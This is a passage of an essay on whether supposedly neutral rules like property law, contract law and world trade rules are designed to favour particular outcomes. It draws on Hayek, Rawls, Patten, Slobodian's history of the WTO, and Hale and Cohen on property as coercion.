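# Whether neutral ground rules decide outcomes in advance

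## What does it mean to call a ground rule neutral?

A ground rule is a general rule about how people may act or acquire things that leaves open who should end up with what. Examples include property law, contract law, open markets, auctions and court procedure. People who disagree about religion, politics or how to live may still be able to agree on such rules, and liberal thinkers have based much of their case for limited government on that possibility. Critics reply that these rules always suit some people and some ways of life better than others, and that their makers sometimes chose them for that reason. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "neutral" can describe either people's reasons for adopting a rule or the rule's effects on them, and a rule that is neutral in one sense is usually not neutral in the other.

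### Rules and ends

The best-known account of what sets ground rules apart comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who contrasted rules with commands in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s. A command is meant to produce a particular result, such as the delivery of this grain to that mill by Friday. A rule covers an unknown number of future cases and people, and specifies only certain features of their actions. For example, whoever promises to deliver grain must deliver it or make good the loss. Farmers, speculators and monasteries can each use this rule for purposes the others do not share or even know about.

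Hayek distinguished the rules of a spontaneous order from those of organizations such as armies and firms. A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone arranging it, and his main example was the market. Its rules must not depend on any purpose, and they must apply equally to everyone, or at least to whole classes of people whom the rule does not pick out by name. An organization's rules fill the gaps that commands leave, differ from one post to another, and make sense only in light of what the people in charge want done. Hayek used the Greek word *nomos* for a universal rule of just conduct and *thesis* for a rule that applies to particular people or serves the rulers' ends, according to a summary of one of his papers by the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a London think tank. The division roughly follows the one between private and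 public law.

Rules without a purpose still shape what happens. Hayek compared their effect to the school experiment in which iron filings arrange themselves around a magnet. We can predict the general shape of the chains but not where a given filing will come to rest, because that depends on its weight, its roughness and where it started. In the same way, he argued, lawmakers can influence the general character of a society but not the position of each person in it.

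Hayek's own text therefore leaves critics two openings. The first is that where each filing ends up depends on its starting place as well as on the magnet. The second is that rules shape the general character of the order, and Hayek accepted that a spontaneous order may rest entirely on rules that somebody designed. A designer who cannot choose which individuals will win may still choose the kind of society, and with it the kind of person who tends to do well there. The historian Quinn Slobodian makes roughly that charge about the architects of the postwar world economy. According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, an essay on the book, Hayek also allowed that law which develops case by case, with no designer, may drift in favour of a ruling elite, and that legislation may then be the only practicable cure.

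Hayek argued that people who disagree about ends can accept such rules because they need to agree only on means, and they do not know whose ends the means will serve. He gave the example of several mothers, each with a desperately ill child, and one doctor. They will never agree on which child he should see first, but if asked beforehand, they will readily agree that he should see the children in some regular order that lets him work faster. People draw lots for the same reason, making the outcome unpredictable so that they can agree on a procedure. He conceded that some people will certainly end up worse off than they would have under a different rule, but the rule gives everyone a better chance, given what they know at the time.

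Hayek's argument depends on people not knowing how a rule will affect them. Suppose the mothers are choosing between seeing the children alphabetically and by age, and one of them knows that her child is first in the alphabet. She has a reason to favour alphabetical order that the others lack, so their agreement would no longer show that the rule improved everybody's chances. Hayek wrote that agreement on ends would be even harder if people knew how a decision would affect particular interests. The same must hold for agreement on rules. The better the parties can predict how they will fare, the less his argument supports the rule they agree on.

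### Neutral in aim and neutral in effect

Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, describes the argument for religious toleration as the classic and perhaps original case for state neutrality. People cared intensely about their faith, and nobody could settle religious truth to everyone's satisfaction, so liberals argued that the state should not endorse any one answer. Later liberals extended the argument to ways of life in general, which philosophers call conceptions of the good.

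In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. On his account, a policy is neutral in aim when the reasons for adopting it do not include promoting one conception of the good life over others. It is neutral in effect when it leaves every way of life equally well placed. In a passage that Rudisill quotes, Rawls hoped that basic institutions would not "be designed to favor any comprehensive doctrine", by which he meant a complete view of how to live. He did not claim that they would be neutral in effect.

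Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, had used the word more strictly. In his sense, a neutral party helps or hinders the rivals in a contest equally, and one section of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is titled "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Will Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, disagreed with Raz and argued that the liberal state should be neutral. Critics had objected that a state claiming neutrality in fact favours individualistic lives, and Kymlicka argued that each version of this objection rested on a misreading. But he did not defend neutrality of effect either. Even the least controversial liberal principles fail that standard. Freedom of speech and association makes it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep followers, because people can leave, and a fair distribution of income makes life harder for people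 with expensive tastes.

A law can be neutral in aim without being neutral in effect. Suppose a town requires every shop to close on Sundays because shop workers want a day off that they can share with their families. The law does not mention religion or single out any shopkeeper. A Christian grocer who never opened on Sundays loses nothing, and no longer loses customers to rivals who did. A Jewish grocer who closes on Saturdays for the Sabbath now trades five days a week instead of six. No one has to abandon Judaism as a result, so the law may have no effect on Judaism's success if success means the number of adherents. But if success means how easily people can live by their convictions, the law has made it harder to live as an observant Jew. Now suppose the next town passes the same law, word for word, to fill its churches. That law is not neutral in aim, but it affects the Jewish grocer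 there in exactly the same way.

Neither standard quite fits ordinary judgement. Patten argues in his 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality* that neutrality of aim permits too much. Legislators might establish the majority's church with no opinion on whether its teaching is true, simply because citizens will obey a state that shares their religion. Their reason favours no creed, yet most people would say the result is plainly not neutral. Neutrality of effect permits too little, since hardly any policy meets it. It also requires a baseline, a state of affairs that people treat as the natural starting point, to determine who has gained or lost. If the baseline is a town where shops open all week, the Jewish grocer loses a day of trade under the Sunday law. If the town has always closed on Sundays, nobody loses anything, and repeal becomes the change that needs defending.

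Patten prefers a third test, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to be equally accommodating to rival ways of life, whatever its reasons and whatever the results. In his example, a local authority lifts a ban on team sports on a public field and lets any group book the field for the sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball and a handful want to play cricket. The softball players now have somewhere to play, but the cricketers, who have the same right, still cannot get a game together. Patten counts the rule as neutral. Much of what people mean when they call property or open markets neutral is neutrality of treatment, and his example shows how little this guarantees about results.

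Another objection concerns the reasons for neutrality. Rudisill considers John Stuart Mill's example of a strict Calvinist who believes that all human good lies in obedience. This person does not think disagreement about the good life is reasonable, so has no reason to accept a state built to accommodate it. Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* that shares the book's title, raises a harder case. Senator Stephen Douglas, Abraham Lincoln's opponent in the 1850s, wanted the national government to take no side on slavery and to let the settlers of each territory decide. Sandel asked how a liberalism that sets moral views aside could oppose slavery without presupposing a moral view. Douglas's proposal had the form of a ground rule, but the enslaved people whose freedom was at stake had no vote under it.

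Patten replies by claiming less for neutrality. He points out that people often have partisan reasons for staying neutral: the United States might keep out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to stay friends with Sweden. A state can also be neutral between ways of life because it holds a particular value, which in his theory is a fair opportunity for people to pursue the lives they have chosen. He adds that this value gives the state a weighty reason for neutrality, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it, and that it does not protect people whose way of life consists in denying others the same opportunity. This reply works, but anyone who defends a ground rule this way has to name the value behind it and can no longer say that the rule is outside the dispute.

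### Three claims inside one accusation

Critics often say that supposedly neutral rules smuggle in an outcome. The accusation contains three claims:

1. The rule has unequal effects.
2. Its makers chose it because of those effects.
3. They presented it as impartial all the same.

Unequal effects, intent and concealment each need their own evidence, as the Sunday law shows. To establish unequal effects, a critic can compare trading days and revenue before and after the law, provided the baseline is clear. These figures don't show what the council wanted. Evidence of intent lies in minutes, letters, earlier drafts and the alternatives the council rejected. The council's refusal to let shopkeepers choose their day of rest is informative if the declared purpose was only that each worker should rest one day in seven. It is less informative if the purpose was a common day off, since letting each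 shop choose would have defeated it. A council may also foresee that the law will harm the Jewish grocer, regret it, and vote for the law anyway, without intending the harm. To show concealment, the critic has to compare what councillors told each other with what they told the town.

A law intended to favour one side may not have that effect. For example, a law passed to increase church attendance may fail to do so. An aim that is not neutral may also be stated openly, as when a town declares that it wishes to honour the Christian Sabbath. But concealing a bias requires intending it, so councillors who sincerely thought their law impartial concealed nothing and were at worst mistaken.

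The claims also differ in weight. Unequal effects alone are a weak complaint because almost every rule has them, so the critic must also argue that they are large, avoidable or unfair. Proof that the effects were intended gives people a reason to distrust the makers, but the rule may still be the best one available. Concealment damages the agreement itself. Hayek's mothers could accept a common procedure because they were all equally ignorant of how it would turn out. If one party knew the outcome and kept quiet, the others agreed to something different from what they thought. The claim that the evidence supports is given in each later section.

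### AI settlements

An AI settlement is a law, treaty or accepted practice that fixes who may hold or use the resources that advanced AI makes valuable. It can be made up of separate parts, such as a court ruling on copyright, a licensing rule for data centres, or asteroid mining that becomes accepted because no government objects in time.

Three resources make good test cases. Computing power means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, along with the buildings and electricity those chips need. Training data means the text, images, code and recordings that the systems learn from, most of which people made for other reasons. Space resources range from orbits and lunar ice to the matter and energy of distant star systems, which are of little use today but might become reachable if AI greatly speeds up engineering. For all three, people have proposed general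 rules that name no winner, such as ownership, free exchange, or first possession, under which an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first. Important parts of the rules for each resource are still undecided, so we can examine what a proposed rule would settle before it takes effect.

These rules also differ in how much the parties can foresee, which should matter most on Hayek's argument. The owners of the largest stocks of chips know who they are and can predict fairly well how they would do under a rule that protects existing holdings. Writers and AI companies know which side of a copyright rule they are on. The parties are much closer to real ignorance about distant space, since nobody knows who will be able to get there, or whether anyone will. Even so, a government or company with a strong launch programme can make a better guess than a country without one.

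## Were the rules of the postwar world economy built to protect a chosen outcome?

The most detailed historical case that people designed general rules for the sake of their results is Slobodian's *Globalists* (2018), which covers trade and foreign investment. It follows a loose group of economists and lawyers from Vienna after the First World War to the opening of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Slobodian argues that they wanted general rules for the world economy because such rules would keep voters from controlling property and trade. Hayek is one of the main characters, so the book is partly a history of what he hoped to achieve with rules that, in his own theory, serve no particular purpose.

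### A world economy without empires

Before 1914 a merchant in Vienna could trade across a large empire in a single currency, and the gold standard tied the major currencies together. The First World War broke up the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, and many of the states that replaced them raised tariffs and gave the vote to people without property. Austria's new socialist-led government brought in unemployment insurance and the eight-hour day. The economist Ludwig von Mises, then secretary of the Vienna Chamber of Commerce, called this Bolshevism, as Alexander Zevin recounts in the London Review of Books. After 1945 the European empires in Asia and Africa broke up too. Slobodian examines how a group of market liberals responded. They wanted to know how to keep trade and investment safe in a world of many sovereign states whose governments needed votes.

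He calls them the Geneva School. Mises, Hayek's former employer and mentor, taught in Geneva from 1934. Gottfried Haberler, another Austrian, wrote there on business cycles for the League of Nations. The group also included Wilhelm Röpke, a German economist who had to emigrate after Hitler took power, and Michael Heilperin, who worked with the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). A later generation, among them Jan Tumlir, Frieder Roessler and Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, worked for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system that preceded the WTO. Historians call these people neoliberals, a label that one of their allies proposed at a meeting in Paris in 1938.

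Slobodian describes how the neoliberals saw the world with two Latin terms, which McCloskey, an economist who reviewed the book, traces to the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Imperium is a state's rule over a territory and the people in it. Dominium is ownership of land, money and goods anywhere on earth. If a Dutch company owns a mine in Indonesia, the Indonesian government has imperium over the territory and the company has dominium over the mine. The neoliberals wanted to put the company's ownership beyond the government's power, so that an election in Indonesia could not change who owned the mine.

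Keeping the two apart takes a lot of law. Slobodian rejects the common view that neoliberals wanted to shrink the state and set markets free. He writes that their founding insight was that the market "does not and cannot take care of itself" (quoted in Burns 2018, *Quinn Slobodian. Globalists*). Their answer was what he calls encasement, building legal institutions around markets to protect them from democratic politics. Farrell (2018), in *Quinn Slobodian*, contrasts this with Karl Polanyi's argument that markets had come loose from society and begun to destroy it. On Slobodian's account, the neoliberals tied markets to new institutions above the state, where national electorates could not easily reach them. A tribunal that can order Indonesia to compensate the Dutch company adds a layer of government. *Imperium, Dominium, Terra*, Slobodian's later reply to legal scholars, quotes Mises's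 blunt statement from 1944 that "force must be used to make debtors pay".

### Hayek's federation

Hayek worked out the logic in *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism*, a September 1939 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation, republished in 2017. As war began, several writers were proposing that democracies form a federation to keep the peace. Hayek supported the idea and asked how it would affect economic policy.

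He began with free movement. If goods, money and people can cross every internal border, the federation becomes one market, and prices differ from place to place only by the cost of transport. A member state can no longer prop up the price of its farmers' milk by limiting supply, because milk will come in from neighbouring states. It has to avoid taxes that would drive capital or workers elsewhere. Even limits on working hours or child labour are hard for a state to keep if its factories compete with those in states without them. National trade unions and cartels lose control of supply in the same way. A state that still wants to help some group of producers has to subsidise them out of ordinary taxes.

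Hayek thought that the federal government would seldom be able to agree to do what the states no longer could. He asked whether a French peasant would pay more for fertiliser to help the British chemical industry, or a Swedish worker pay more for oranges to help a grower in California. People accept such sacrifices for their compatriots, he argued, but a federation of many peoples could not count on that sympathy. Some policies would therefore be carried out "by the federation or by nobody at all", there would have to be "less government all round", and socialist planning would be impossible at both levels. He also wanted the federation to have the power to stop states from interfering with the common market, even where it had no power to act in their place.

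Hayek himself predicted these effects. He also claimed that federal policy would be so long-term that nobody could tell how it would affect particular people or groups, so the strongest interests could not fight over it. This is close to his argument that people can agree on rules when they do not know whom the rules will help. But he could foresee quite well what federation would do to one political programme. A voter in 1939 who wanted a planned economy could see that she would lose under federation without knowing whether she would end up as a farmer or a clerk, so for her the choice of rules was already a choice between ends.

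Hayek's essay is also evidence of design, although his declared aim was peace. He argued that a federation needed a liberal economy to hold it together, and he plainly welcomed that result, since he called giving up national sovereignty the logical completion of the liberal programme. *Fighting the State* (2019), a review essay by the German sociologist Streeck, goes further and describes Hayek's federations as a way to enshrine a liberal economy "disguised as a by-product" of peace. Hayek's essay does not support the word "disguised", because he warns at the start that economic union will frustrate widely held ambitions, spends several pages on which ones, and ends by refusing to apologise for pointing out the difficulties.

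Hayek's forecast was partly wrong. The six states that founded the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1957 adopted rules on free movement much like the ones he had described. Zevin regards this as neoliberalism's most important constitutional breakthrough, because people could enforce those rules in national courts against their own governments. But the six states also agreed to support farm prices in common, which Hayek had thought very unlikely, so consumers in Hamburg paid more to help farmers in Normandy.

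### One country, one vote

After the Second World War the Allies planned three bodies to govern the world economy: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and an International Trade Organization (ITO). Votes in the IMF and the World Bank depended largely on how much each member had paid in. The ITO would have given each country one vote, and delegates from Latin America and Asia wanted exemptions from free trade to build up their own industries. Heilperin campaigned against the ITO because he opposed the "transposition of democracy into international relations", a phrase Farrell takes from *Globalists*.

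Neither voting rule was neutral in effect. One vote per country gives Honduras as much say as the United States, while votes in proportion to money give every dollar equal weight. Supporters of either rule could call it the natural baseline and the other a distortion.

The ITO never came into being. Zevin writes that the neoliberals sank it, which gives them too much credit. More than fifty governments signed its charter in Havana in 1948, but the United States Congress never approved it. American protectionists opposed it because of its tariff cuts, and free traders opposed it because of its exemptions. The episode makes clear what Heilperin wanted and why, but it doesn't show that he caused the outcome.

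Heilperin also wrote the ICC's code for protecting foreign investment, which put foreign investors' claims ahead of the powers of the state where they invested. According to Farrell, Philip Cortney, another campaigner for investors, presented their freedom to move capital and their protection from expropriation as human rights. This is the closest the early story comes to concealment, because he described protections that mattered mostly to people with money abroad as rights that belong to everyone. But the ICC put the code forward as a proposal for protecting investors, so readers could hardly have mistaken its purpose.

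Governments did not adopt the code in the 1940s, but similar protections came back decades later in bilateral investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. Slobodian discusses the legal scholar Ntina Tzouvala's argument that such treaties restricted what South African governments could do to redistribute wealth after apartheid. The treaties followed a standard template and did not mention race, but they protected existing property, most of which was in white hands after apartheid. The case is also among the clearest examples of how rules work when starting shares are unequal.

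GATT, which 23 countries had agreed to in 1947 as a stopgap, survived the failure of the ITO. Its central rule is that a tariff cut offered to one member must go to all of them. In his 1958 report for GATT, Haberler used this principle against Europe. The EEC planned to admit bananas, coffee and cocoa from its members' colonies on better terms than the same goods from Latin America, and he called for equal access. In May 1959 fifteen African, Asian, Caribbean and Latin American countries used his argument in their own complaints about Europe. The historian Tehila Sasson points out this alliance in *Roundtable XX-27* (Steinmetz-Jenkins, Getachew and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of *Globalists*. The alliance counts against the view that the rules were simply a device for rich countries, because in this case a rule against discrimination suited Brazil and Ghana better than France.

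### The New International Economic Order and the WTO

By the 1970s many poor countries had concluded that equal rules were not enough. India's delegate to GATT had often argued that equal treatment is possible only among equals. In 1974, when high commodity prices had given these countries some leverage, they won a majority in the UN General Assembly for a non-binding resolution calling for a New International Economic Order (NIEO). It claimed for every state the right to control its natural resources, regulate multinational companies and nationalise their assets, with the state's own courts deciding on compensation. Its supporters also wanted better access to rich countries' markets without having to open their own to the same degree.

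The Geneva economists saw this as an attack on the idea of common rules. According to Zevin, Haberler considered the demands a greater danger to liberty than communism was. Haberler started from equal rules and thought every exemption needed a justification. The governments behind the NIEO started from the distribution of wealth that empire had left, so they thought a rule that treated Britain and Ghana identically needed a justification too.

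At GATT, Tumlir, Roessler and Petersmann worked on an answer, drawing on Hayek's later writings about law and on the European Court of Justice. They wanted binding rules to restrain governments and guard against a possible takeover of GATT by the votes of its many developing members. They also claimed that the rules would strengthen governments at home, because a minister who cannot legally grant a tariff can more easily refuse the industry that asks for one. The WTO, which replaced GATT's loose arrangements in 1995, had some of what they hoped for. It covered services and intellectual property as well as goods. A government that lost a case could no longer block the ruling by itself, as it could under GATT. An Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law, and a government that ignored a ruling could face tariffs authorised by the WTO.

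The evidence on the rules' effects is mixed, but it weakens the case of the system's defenders more than that of its critics. Jeff Hummel, a free-market economist who reviewed Slobodian's book for Econlib, credits it with showing how rich countries, the United States above all, pressed free trade on others while exempting themselves, especially through farm subsidies. Rules that applied equally to cotton and software would still have affected Mali and California differently, but the actual rules were unequal even on paper, because they made a large exception for crops that poor countries export.

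There is good evidence that officials designed the rules to protect a chosen outcome, because they wrote down what they wanted and why. There is less evidence that this was the aim of the governments that negotiated and ratified the agreements, and they had the power. The founders spoke openly about what they were building, which suggests they were not trying to conceal it. Peter Sutherland, the WTO's first head, gave a public lecture in Hayek's memory in London in 1994 and said that the new organisation rested on two of Hayek's insights, about prices and about the rule of law. His successor, Renato Ruggiero, said that "we are writing the constitution of a single global economy", as First Things' *Undoing the Demos* quotes him.

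### How much did the Geneva School cause?

Critics have challenged the book most on causation. Janek Wasserman, a historian of Austrian economics, doubts in the roundtable that there was a Geneva School at all. None of its members came from the city, few spent long there, and Hayek had little connection with it. Mises had developed his main ideas before he moved there. The officials of the 1970s and 1980s seem to belong to the school only because they thought in Hayek's terms. Wasserman also finds, from Hayek's letters and the reviews of his books, that reactions to his work in these years were muted, which is odd if his ideas were remaking world trade.

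Slobodian answers some of this well. Mises turned to international federation only after he reached Geneva, Hayek lectured there on money and international order, and Tumlir, Roessler and Petersmann worked in the city for years before the WTO existed. Slobodian concedes that he uses "Geneva School" as both a historical description and a category of analysis, and that he took some liberties to make the description fit. This barely weakens his argument, because the documents show what Heilperin or Petersmann wanted whether or not the two belonged to one school. The label matters only if his argument needs a single project that ran for seventy years, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the separate episodes.

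A more serious problem is showing that Haberler's circle influenced the institutions. Hummel points out that nearly all economists favour free trade, so the fact that trade rules came to resemble what Haberler wanted does not show that his circle was responsible. Farrell, who admires the book, warns readers against treating it as proof of a neoliberal plot, and says that Slobodian acknowledges the point. Farrell notes that national negotiators made the WTO, and that Keynesians, ambitious bureaucrats and business lobbyists all influenced international institutions. *How to Think About the Battle for the State at the WTO* says the idea that GATT had always had a neoliberal purpose gained ground only after the Cold War, in a mood of liberal triumph, and that critics of the system now repeat it. The original treaty fits the idea badly. For example, it let governments restrict imports to protect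 their currency reserves, which Mises would not have allowed.

Slobodian criticizes his own book more harshly than any of its reviewers do. Adom Getachew, a political theorist, had noted that he never explains why the neoliberals lost in the 1940s and won in the 1980s. He replies that the main cause was finance, which the book hardly covers. In 1979 the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply, and countries in Latin America and Africa that had borrowed in dollars could no longer service their debts. The IMF lent to them on condition that they opened markets and cut spending. A government in that position accepts the terms because the alternative is bankruptcy, and the legal theories of GATT's officials have little to do with it. If this is right, and it probably is, *Globalists* explains the content of the rules better than why countries accepted them.

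### Was it the market or democracy that they encased?

Streeck accepts most of Slobodian's history but thinks the neoliberals walled off democracy, not the market. In his reading, they let voters decide about flags, marriage and national culture but kept democratic control from spreading to property and trade. He describes democracy and capitalism as deadly enemies that can live together only with a firewall between them. Parts of the neoliberals' plans fit this reading. Mises proposed a central European union in which each nation would keep its own anthem and coins, while commissioners appointed by the League of Nations would control budgets and taxes.

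The choice of metaphor affects who has the burden of proof. If the market is inside the case, the rules look like protection, and the critic has to show what harm they do. If democracy is inside, the rules look like confinement, and the defender has to explain why voters should accept them. But a firewall keeps fire from spreading in both directions, and neither metaphor shows whether a particular limit is a good one. Hummel complains that Slobodian treats democracy and the rule of law as opposites without defining democracy. He has a point, because every constitution that protects religious minorities also limits what a majority can do.

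A better question is what a rule lets voters do. Timothy Shenk, another of the reviewers in Steinmetz-Jenkins and colleagues, discusses Henry Simons, the Chicago economist who taught Milton Friedman. Simons wanted central bankers to follow a simple published rule, such as a fixed growth rate for the money supply, so that ordinary voters could see whether officials had kept to it and punish them if not. His rule constrained experts on behalf of the electorate, while Heilperin's investment code constrained governments whatever their electorates wanted. Both rules are general, so we can't tell which kind a rule is from its generality alone.

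The WTO falls somewhere between them. Any member may leave on six months' notice, so its voters legally have the final say. In practice, a country that leaves loses every other member's tariff commitments at once, and changing the rules from inside requires near-unanimity. A large economy could still choose to leave despite the expense, but a small exporter with heavy debts hardly could.

People who set out their aims in journals, books and public lectures have not concealed them. Streeck replies, in effect, that publication is not enough, because when German economists brought their plans to Brussels, almost nobody else understood what the plans would do. This may well be true, and if so, non-experts were at a real disadvantage, but that is not deceit. Neither Slobodian nor his reviewers produce a letter in which negotiators agreed to tell their parliaments something different from what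 they told each other. The evidence supports unequal effects, and intent on the part of some influential people who wrote the rules, but it does not show that the governments that signed them shared that intent or that anyone hid it.

### The rules after 1995

If the neoliberals built the system to lock in an outcome, its later history should show how well they succeeded. A 1979 GATT decision had weakened their principle of equal treatment before the WTO opened. It lets rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries than on the same goods from each other. The WTO kept the decision, although, as Slobodian notes, its framers disliked such special treatment. Developing countries won part of what they had sought through the NIEO, but in a weak form, because rich countries decide which goods to include and may withdraw the preference.

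China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports then grew faster than almost anyone had predicted, while its ruling party continued to plan the economy. American steel companies were among the losers. *The Backlash Against Neoliberal Globalization from Above* (Slobodian 2021) shows that steel lobbyists helped to frame the case against the trade system, and that all of Donald Trump's main trade advisers had links to the industry. Some powerful people in the system's strongest country therefore believed that the rules worked against them. If the rules were designed to protect American business, they failed to protect some of it.

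The United States then disabled the WTO's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, by blocking the appointment of new members, which requires the consent of every government. It did so under presidents of both parties, complaining that the judges had gone beyond their powers. Since December 2019 the body has had fewer than the three members it needs to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but the appeal cannot be heard, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States made such an appeal after a panel ruled in 2022 against the steel tariffs that Trump had imposed on grounds of national security.

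In April 2025 Trump announced a tariff of 10 per cent on imports from almost every country and higher rates for dozens of them. GATT's central rule forbids members to discriminate between trading partners in this way, but foreign governments could not stop the tariffs by complaining to the WTO. American importers challenged them under domestic law, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers act the president had relied on did not authorise tariffs. His administration then turned to other trade statutes.

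The neoliberals may still have succeeded in encasing markets in some places. Debtor governments in the 1980s could not ignore the IMF, and Zevin points to what European institutions imposed on Greece after the financial crisis. The rules bound the countries least able to break them. This is a worse result than either Hayek or his critics described, since a general rule was supposed to be fair because it applied to everyone, and these rules bound only the weak.

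Slobodian's next books follow the people who gave up on world institutions. *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) is about special economic zones, tax havens and plans for private cities, where investors escape democratic control by leaving a country's ordinary law instead of placing a higher law above it. *Hayek's Bastards* (2025) traces part of today's nationalist right to neoliberals who turned to race, inherited intelligence and hard borders. Slobodian had played down race in *Globalists*, where he treated Röpke's public defence of apartheid as an exception. He withdrew that judgement in his reply to the roundtable, citing a symposium on "human differentiation" that a free-market institute held in Switzerland in 1972. A sceptical review of *Hayek's Bastards* in UnHerd observes that the left long saw neoliberal globalization as its enemies' main goal and now struggles to explain why an American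 president is dismantling it. Part of Slobodian's answer is that these people cared more about protecting property than about any one set of institutions, and some of them came to think that the nation state would protect it better.

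## Can the law of property and contract avoid taking sides?

The Geneva School wanted to keep ownership out of the reach of governments, on the assumption that owning things and governing people are separate activities. Two scholars in New York had already rejected that assumption in the 1920s. They argued that property law determines who can compel whom to do what, so a government that only protects property and enforces contracts still helps decide how the national income is divided.

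### A worker who must eat

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), Robert Hale, an economist who taught at Columbia Law School, reviewed a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the state to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts, regulate monopolies and mostly leave people alone. He believed that people in such an economy would deal with one another by consent. Hale answered him by asking what happens to a person who owns nothing.

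A person who owns no property must still eat. No law forbids eating in general, but all the food in the country has an owner, and the law of property forbids him to eat any of it without the owner's consent. Owners seldom give food away, so he needs money. He can't grow his own food without land, which also has an owner. Making goods to sell takes machinery, and the owners of machinery will let him use it only if they keep what he makes. He therefore has to work for someone who has money, and he bargains over the wage knowing that the police will stop him if he takes food without the owner's consent. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners.

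Hale also called it coercion when customers keep their cash or workers withhold their labour. An employer would have to feed his workers anyway, as he feeds his horses, to keep them fit for work. He gives them more than that only out of generosity, a sense of duty, or fear that they will leave. Income, on this view, is "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons", and its size depends on how strong those weapons are.

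One objection is that an employer who offers a wage is promising something rather than making a threat. Hale replied with the example of a motorist who tells a pedestrian that, for a thousand dollars, he will take care not to run him over. This is worded as a promise, but most people would call it a threat, because the motorist already has a duty to take care. Whether we hear a threat or a promise depends on what we think the speaker already owed. So anyone who calls the wage bargain free because the employer only made an offer has already assumed that the employer owed the worker nothing, which is part of what Hale and Carver disagreed about.

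The philosopher Morris Cohen reached a similar conclusion from the lawyers' distinction between dominium and imperium, the terms Slobodian uses for the Geneva School. *Property and Sovereignty* (Cohen, 1927) argued that property is a relation between people. A farmer's title to a plough gives him the right to keep everyone else from using it, though it does not give him the strength to use it or a field to use it in. If his neighbour cannot live without ploughing, the farmer can make the neighbour do what he wants. Dominium over things is therefore also a kind of imperium over people. Cohen added that property law settles who will get goods that do not exist yet. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a 6 per cent return on its investment, it gives the company a share of what other people will produce, which works much like a power to tax them.

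Neither man thought he had made a case against private property. Hale wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and Cohen thought that civilised life may well need compulsion in the economy as it does in politics. Cohen concluded that we should judge property law by the standards we apply to any other form of government.

Cohen's comparison of owners with governments can be taken too far. A later article, also titled *Property and Sovereignty*, accepts that owners and sovereigns both tell others what to do, but argues that the scope of their authority differs and that confusing the two causes harm. A landlord can evict a tenant, for instance, but cannot punish a stranger in the next street. This objection does not affect Cohen's argument about the neighbour and the plough.

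### The fallback and the wage

Hale had no formula for how much the law changes a wage, but bargaining theory provides one. Its central idea is the fallback, what each party gets if they fail to agree.

Suppose a baker's job creates 100 a day. Without an agreement, she would earn 20 in casual work and the bakery's owner would make 40 by renting out the ovens. That is 60 in total, so the agreement produces a gain of 40. If they split the gain equally, each gets 20 more than they would without the agreement, so her wage is 40 and the owner keeps 60.

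Her fallback is only 20 because she once signed a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival bakery if she left. Now suppose that the courts stop enforcing these clauses, and that a rival would pay her 40. The gain from staying shrinks to 20, each side gets half of it, and her wage rises to 50. Nobody has passed a law about wages or prices, the job still creates 100, and the baker has not moved. The general rule is:

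**wage = worker's fallback + ½ × (value of the job − worker's fallback − owner's fallback)**

Economists call this the Nash bargain with equal bargaining power, after the mathematician John Nash, who published the theory in 1950. Nash argued that two rational parties would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. When the gains must add up to 40, their product is largest if each is 20 (20 × 20 = 400, while 10 × 30 = 300), so the parties split the gain equally.

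The formula simplifies to half the job's value, plus half the worker's fallback, minus half the owner's. If the law raises the worker's fallback by 2, her wage rises by 1, and if it raises the owner's fallback by 2, her wage falls by 1. If a change in the law made the baker easier to replace and raised the owner's fallback from 40 to 60, her original wage of 40 would fall to 30.

The equal split is an assumption, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it. A baker who is bad at holding out might get only a quarter of the gain, in which case she would earn 30 while the clause is binding and 45 once it is not. The result is also consistent with Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will put resources to the same use no matter who starts with the legal right. The baker goes on baking either way, and only the division of the 100 changes.

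Once the baker's fallback passes 60, no wage leaves both sides better off, and the job disappears, just as it would under a minimum wage above 60. The economy gains if her fallback rose because a rival can use her skills better. But if it rose because the state pays her 70 a day not to work, the economy loses the difference between the 100 she helped to produce and the 40 that the ovens earn without her.

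Courts must either enforce non-compete clauses, in which case the wage is 40, or refuse to, in which case it is 50. Both rules are general, neither mentions bakers, and either can be defended as the natural rule. An owner can say that courts should hold people to their promises, and a worker can say that courts should not stop anyone from earning a living.

### The common law as a baseline

For about thirty years the United States Supreme Court treated the common law, the body of rules that judges had built up case by case, as natural, according to an influential reading by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakeries from employing anyone for more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the Court struck down the limit by five votes to four because it violated liberty of contract.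 Many critics have accused the justices of judicial activism, meaning that they imposed their own policy. Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy", a 1987 article, that their main error was their choice of baseline. As Bernstein (2003) summarises the thesis in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the justices thought that markets under the common law were part of nature and not a legal construct, and they judged everything else the state did against those markets. A law that moved money towards workers therefore looked partisan to them, while leaving the common law alone looked like doing nothing.

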